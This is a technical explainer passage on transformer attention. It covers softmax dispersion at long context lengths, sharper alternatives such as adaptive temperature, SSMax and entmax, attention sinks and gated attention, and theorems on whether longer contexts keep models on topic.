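*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The paper calls a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of inputs, however many there are. For example, the maximum of a list is sharp, but the average is not.

Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores in a context of n tokens. Every attention weight then lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. If δ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n, every weight shrinks as 1/n.

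The theorem shows that transformers with a finite vocabulary have such a limit. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so their outputs stay bounded, and attention only takes averages. The scores in every layer therefore stay within fixed bounds at every context length. The proof assumes softmax attention over the whole context, so it doesn't cover a head that attends only to a fixed window of recent tokens.

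This is consistent with Li and colleagues' theorem, in which d grows while n stays fixed. Here n grows while d stays bounded. Selection stays sharp only if d grows at least as fast as ln n.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and predict a feature of it. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items. The table gives its accuracy on larger sets, with and without a correction called adaptive temperature.

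| Items in the set | Accuracy | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 512 | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Attention spread out as the sets grew, as the theorem predicts. But larger sets also make this task harder because the head has to distinguish values that are closer together. If the items are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average difference between the largest and the second largest is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. Sometimes the head scores the wrong item highest. In the simplified layer, a longer context adds competing items but doesn't bring them closer to the top one.

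The researchers also measured δ in Google's Gemma language models, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, δ averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. By the formula above, a head with a δ of 5.7 can give no single token more than about 7% of its attention in a context of that length. A head with a δ of 14.8 can give one token over 99% among 4,000, and 72% among a million. Some of Gemma's heads can therefore strongly select a single position, but a typical head cannot.

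Veličković and colleagues suggest that δ stays this small because noise in the training data stops the weights from growing and because the gradient fades once attention is sharp. In the one-layer theory, the first reason corresponds to the finite gaps between tied tokens, and the second to the logarithmic growth of the other gaps.

### Sharper alternatives to plain softmax

Adaptive temperature divides all the scores by a number below 1 when the attention weights look too spread out. It needs no retraining, but it raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in the table. The researchers also fine-tuned the 2B Gemma model with this correction on thirty algorithmic tasks, and the model did better than with ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all of them. They call the method ad hoc and point out that their theorem still applies to it.

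Other methods multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the context length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which blames dispersion for failed retrieval at the scale of a million tokens, describes one called SSMax. It multiplies every score by s log n, where s is a tuned constant. The weight on the selected token becomes

1 / (1 + n^(1 − sd))

If sd is 1.3, the weight rises from 0.89 against 1,000 other tokens to 0.98 against a million. If sd is 0.7, it falls from 0.11 to 0.02. So scaling by log n keeps attention sharp only if the original gap is large enough.

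Researchers disagree about the right factor. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, cites an analysis that finds log n necessary. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reports proposals ranging from (log n)^(1/2) to (log n)² and proves that the right factor depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. Too small a factor fails to separate the top competitors, and too large a factor makes attention collapse onto very few tokens. When n competitors all trail the top score by the same amount, as in the formula above, the factor is log n. If the scores are independent draws from a Gaussian, the gap between the top score and the average widens as n grows, and a factor of order (log n)^(1/2) is enough.

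*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k tokens have a high score and all the others share a sufficiently lower one, each of the k keeps a weight of about 1/k however long the context becomes. For α = 2, a token whose score is at least 1 higher than every other gets all the attention. Selection can therefore be complete without the query-key weights growing forever, but the scores of tokens with zero weight no longer receive a training signal.

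*Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) keeps the softmax but rescales and shifts the scores by position. It reports that models with this change work on contexts at least 16 times as long as their training contexts.

### What a head does when it has nothing to retrieve

A head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token in the context would improve the prediction. The head can leave the prediction almost unchanged by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. In large language models, this token is usually the first one in the context, and researchers call it an attention sink.

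Li and colleagues' simplified layer can't form attention sinks, because it predicts whatever token it attends to. Sinks can form only if the layer has trainable values and another path to the output.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) produce sinks in a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer (*Active-Dormant Attention Heads*). Their synthetic task, Bigram-Backcopy, uses 64 characters and begins every sequence with a special start token. After most characters, the next one comes from a Markov chain with letter statistics from Shakespeare. After a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "at" is followed by "a".

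In the trained model, attention goes to the preceding character when the query is a trigger, and mostly to the start token otherwise. The start token also has the shortest value vector. Switching off the attention head made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but didn't change the others, so the head is active for triggers and dormant for other query tokens. Switching off the feed-forward layer ruined the Markov predictions but left much of the copying intact.

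### How training creates the sink

Guo and colleagues explain this with a reduced model. They assume that the feed-forward layer already predicts the Markov chain perfectly, so attention can only make the prediction worse when the query is a non-trigger token. The start token has a score of α, and the M other tokens each have a score of 0. The start token's attention weight is then 1/(1 + M e^(−α)), the same formula as at the start of this section.

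If the start token's value vector has no effect on the prediction, gradient flow makes the score grow as

α ≈ ½ log t

The factor of ½ arises because the loss rises with the square of the disturbance that other tokens cause in the prediction. It does so because the undisturbed prediction is already the best one. The disturbance is proportional to e^(−α), so the slope of the loss shrinks as e^(−2α). In the two-token example, the slope shrinks only as e^(−d), which gives log t without the ½. Halving the attention that a dormant head leaves on other tokens therefore takes four times as much training, while halving the attention on a wrong token in the two-token example takes twice as much.

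If α is large and held constant, gradient flow also drives the start token's value vector towards one with almost equal entries, which raises every logit by almost the same amount and so has almost no effect on the probabilities. If the entries start as random numbers, this shortens the vector by a factor of about √V for a vocabulary of V tokens, or about 8 for the 64 characters. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement, because the start token gets more attention when its value vector has little effect on the prediction, and more attention reduces that effect further.

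The theorem doesn't require a sink. For any α, some value vector for the start token cancels what the other tokens add, which minimizes the loss. Trained models still end up with a large α, probably because token counts differ between real contexts, whereas in the theory they are the same in every context. No single value vector can cancel what the other tokens add in all real contexts, but a large α works for every one.

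In the full one-layer model, the start token's lead in score grew roughly logarithmically with the step count from step 1,000 to step 10,000. Growth then sped up before the lead settled at around 100,000 steps. Guo and colleagues also replaced the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. The model learned the task within 200 steps and no sink formed.

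### Sinks in large models

Guo and colleagues found a head of the same kind in Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta. The head attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on code. Switching it off raised the loss substantially on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia.

They also followed one layer of OLMo-7B through training, using checkpoints its developers had published. On a short prompt about summer and winter, the first token and the full stop soon received more than 90% of the attention between them, averaged over the layer's heads. Their value vectors shrank while the gap between their scores and the lower scores of other tokens grew. By the end of training, different query tokens gave the first token nearly identical scores, as the theory predicts. The researchers consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in large models inconclusive.

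Dispersion affects sinks too. If α is 9.1, the sink gets 90% of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens but less than 1% when there are a million. At that length, a dormant head would start to add an average of the whole text to the prediction.

### Giving the head an off switch

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let each head reduce its own output directly. They multiply the result of attention by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the query token's current vector. If these numbers are near 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

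"Gated Attention for Large Language Models" compares more than 30 variants of gated attention in models with 15 billion parameters (2.54 billion active per token) and 1.7 billion parameters. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. With a separate gate for each head, these figures fell to 4.8% and 4%.

The gates also improved the predictions. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 6.03 to 5.76 in the larger model. Adding a similar number of parameters as extra query heads lowered it only to 5.95. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the gate's nonlinearity, so the gain doesn't show that sinks made the predictions worse.

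Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) summarise two further results from that work in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. On a long-context test with 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. When all the heads shared one gate, the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. That fits Guo and colleagues' account, since one head may be dormant while another is active for the same query token.

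Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about a million parameters. Gating did not reproduce its published effect at this size, but changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink without any change to the architecture. They conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. However, Guo and colleagues' ReLU experiment removed the sink without changing the task, which suggests that both the objective and the architecture matter. A sink seems to need a task that leaves the head with nothing to do for some queries and a softmax that forces it to attend anyway.

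It may also matter when the gates are added. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) added gates to two already trained Qwen3 models by fine-tuning, and the gates performed worse than the paper's own method for weakening sinks. Qiu and colleagues had trained with gates from the start. There is also little evidence for the longest contexts. Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, combines gated attention with linear attention, but Rizwan and colleagues point out that its developers published benchmark scores and no measurements of sinks.

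### Do longer contexts keep a model on topic?

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez proved that merging two data sets can turn a strict priority into a tie but not reverse it. They use the same framework to study changes of topic. They define a topic as a set of token-priority graphs, one for each query token. A context belongs to the topic if all its tokens appear in the graph for its last token.

They then compare two layers on a context from topic A, the first trained only on A and the second on A and B together. The second layer keeps the topic if its most probable token is among the first layer's most probable tokens. If it doesn't keep the topic, but its set of most probable tokens includes all of the first layer's, the context is ambiguous. Any other outcome counts as a change of topic.

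The theorem on context length assumes that each token of a longer context is drawn independently from the tokens of a shorter one. If each highest-priority token is more likely to be drawn than any lower-priority token, the probability of a topic change tends to zero as the context grows. A topic change requires a lower-priority token to outnumber the highest-priority ones. This becomes unlikely in a long context because, by the law of large numbers, each token's share of the context approaches its probability of being drawn.

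The condition on the drawing probabilities is essential. In one of the paper's examples, the context has one copy of a high-priority token and three of a low-priority one. The layer trained on A gives the high-priority token a weight of 0.70 and each low-priority copy 0.10, so it predicts the high-priority token. The layer trained on both topics gives them 0.40 and 0.20, so the three low-priority copies together have a weight of 0.60 and the topic changes. If a longer context keeps the one-to-three ratio, the topic change becomes more certain as the context grows.

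A second part of the theorem concerns ambiguity, which Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez represent by the number of tokens that share the highest priority. Increasing this number doesn't make a lower-priority token more likely to outnumber them all. Outnumbering them is necessary for a topic change, so the result limits how often a change can happen but doesn't give its probability.

In simulations with ten tokens, the layers trained on contexts of four tokens and then predicted from longer ones.

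| Context length | Topic changes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.54% |
| 16 | 1.40% |
| 64 | 0.86% |
| 128 | 0.34% |
| 512 | 0% |

The rate rises before it falls, which is consistent with the theorem, since it covers only the limit. The test contexts also favoured high-priority tokens, in line with the theorem's main condition. When the researchers made the graphs denser, and so more ambiguous, topic changes fell from 1.52% to 0.72%.

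### The test on large models

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez then tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Claude-3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, all leading models in early 2025. They used 100 research papers from March 2025 and treated each paper as a topic. Each model had to continue a paper's abstract from its first 10 to 150 words. In one condition, the prompt also contained three excerpts from that paper. The second condition added three excerpts from an unrelated paper to that prompt. They measured how similar the two continuations were and took high similarity as a sign that the model had stayed on topic.

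Similarity tended to rise with input length in all four models. It generally kept rising in a further test with 310 to 1,210 words from the introductions of 50 papers, though only slightly for DeepSeek-V3. Greater ambiguity, measured by how dissimilar a paper's keywords were, did not appear to lower similarity.

These results agree with the direction of the theorem, but the second topic enters through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas in the theory it enters through the training data and changes them. A longer opening also makes it easier to recognise which excerpts belong to the paper, and the excerpts may well include the rest of the abstract. A model could therefore stay on topic for reasons unrelated to token priorities or counts. The researchers contrast the models with human thought, which they describe as more likely to wander in long conversations, but they did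 not run the task with people.

### Which findings test the one-layer theory?

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez's simulations test Li and colleagues' theorem directly. On merged data, the correlation between the trained matrix and the max-margin solution approached 1 for vocabularies of 6, 10 and 14 tokens, though more slowly than on either topic alone. But the simulated layers were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The experiment with the four large models measures only the text they generate, so its results are consistent with the theory but don't test the theorem directly.

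The dispersion theorem limits how far hard retrieval can carry over to longer contexts. Because it holds for any fixed weights, it doesn't test what gradient descent learns. The measurements of Gemma's scores show how large the gaps between them are in a real model, but not whether those gaps follow the order in a token-priority graph.

Guo and colleagues' study of OLMo tests predictions from a one-layer theory on a large model, but that theory concerns idle heads with trainable values rather than Li and colleagues' copying layer. It also makes sharp attention harder to interpret, because a head that puts 90% of its weight on one token may be retrieving nothing. To test Li and colleagues' account in a large model, researchers would have to build the priority graphs from the model's training text and compare them with the attention scores in its first layer.
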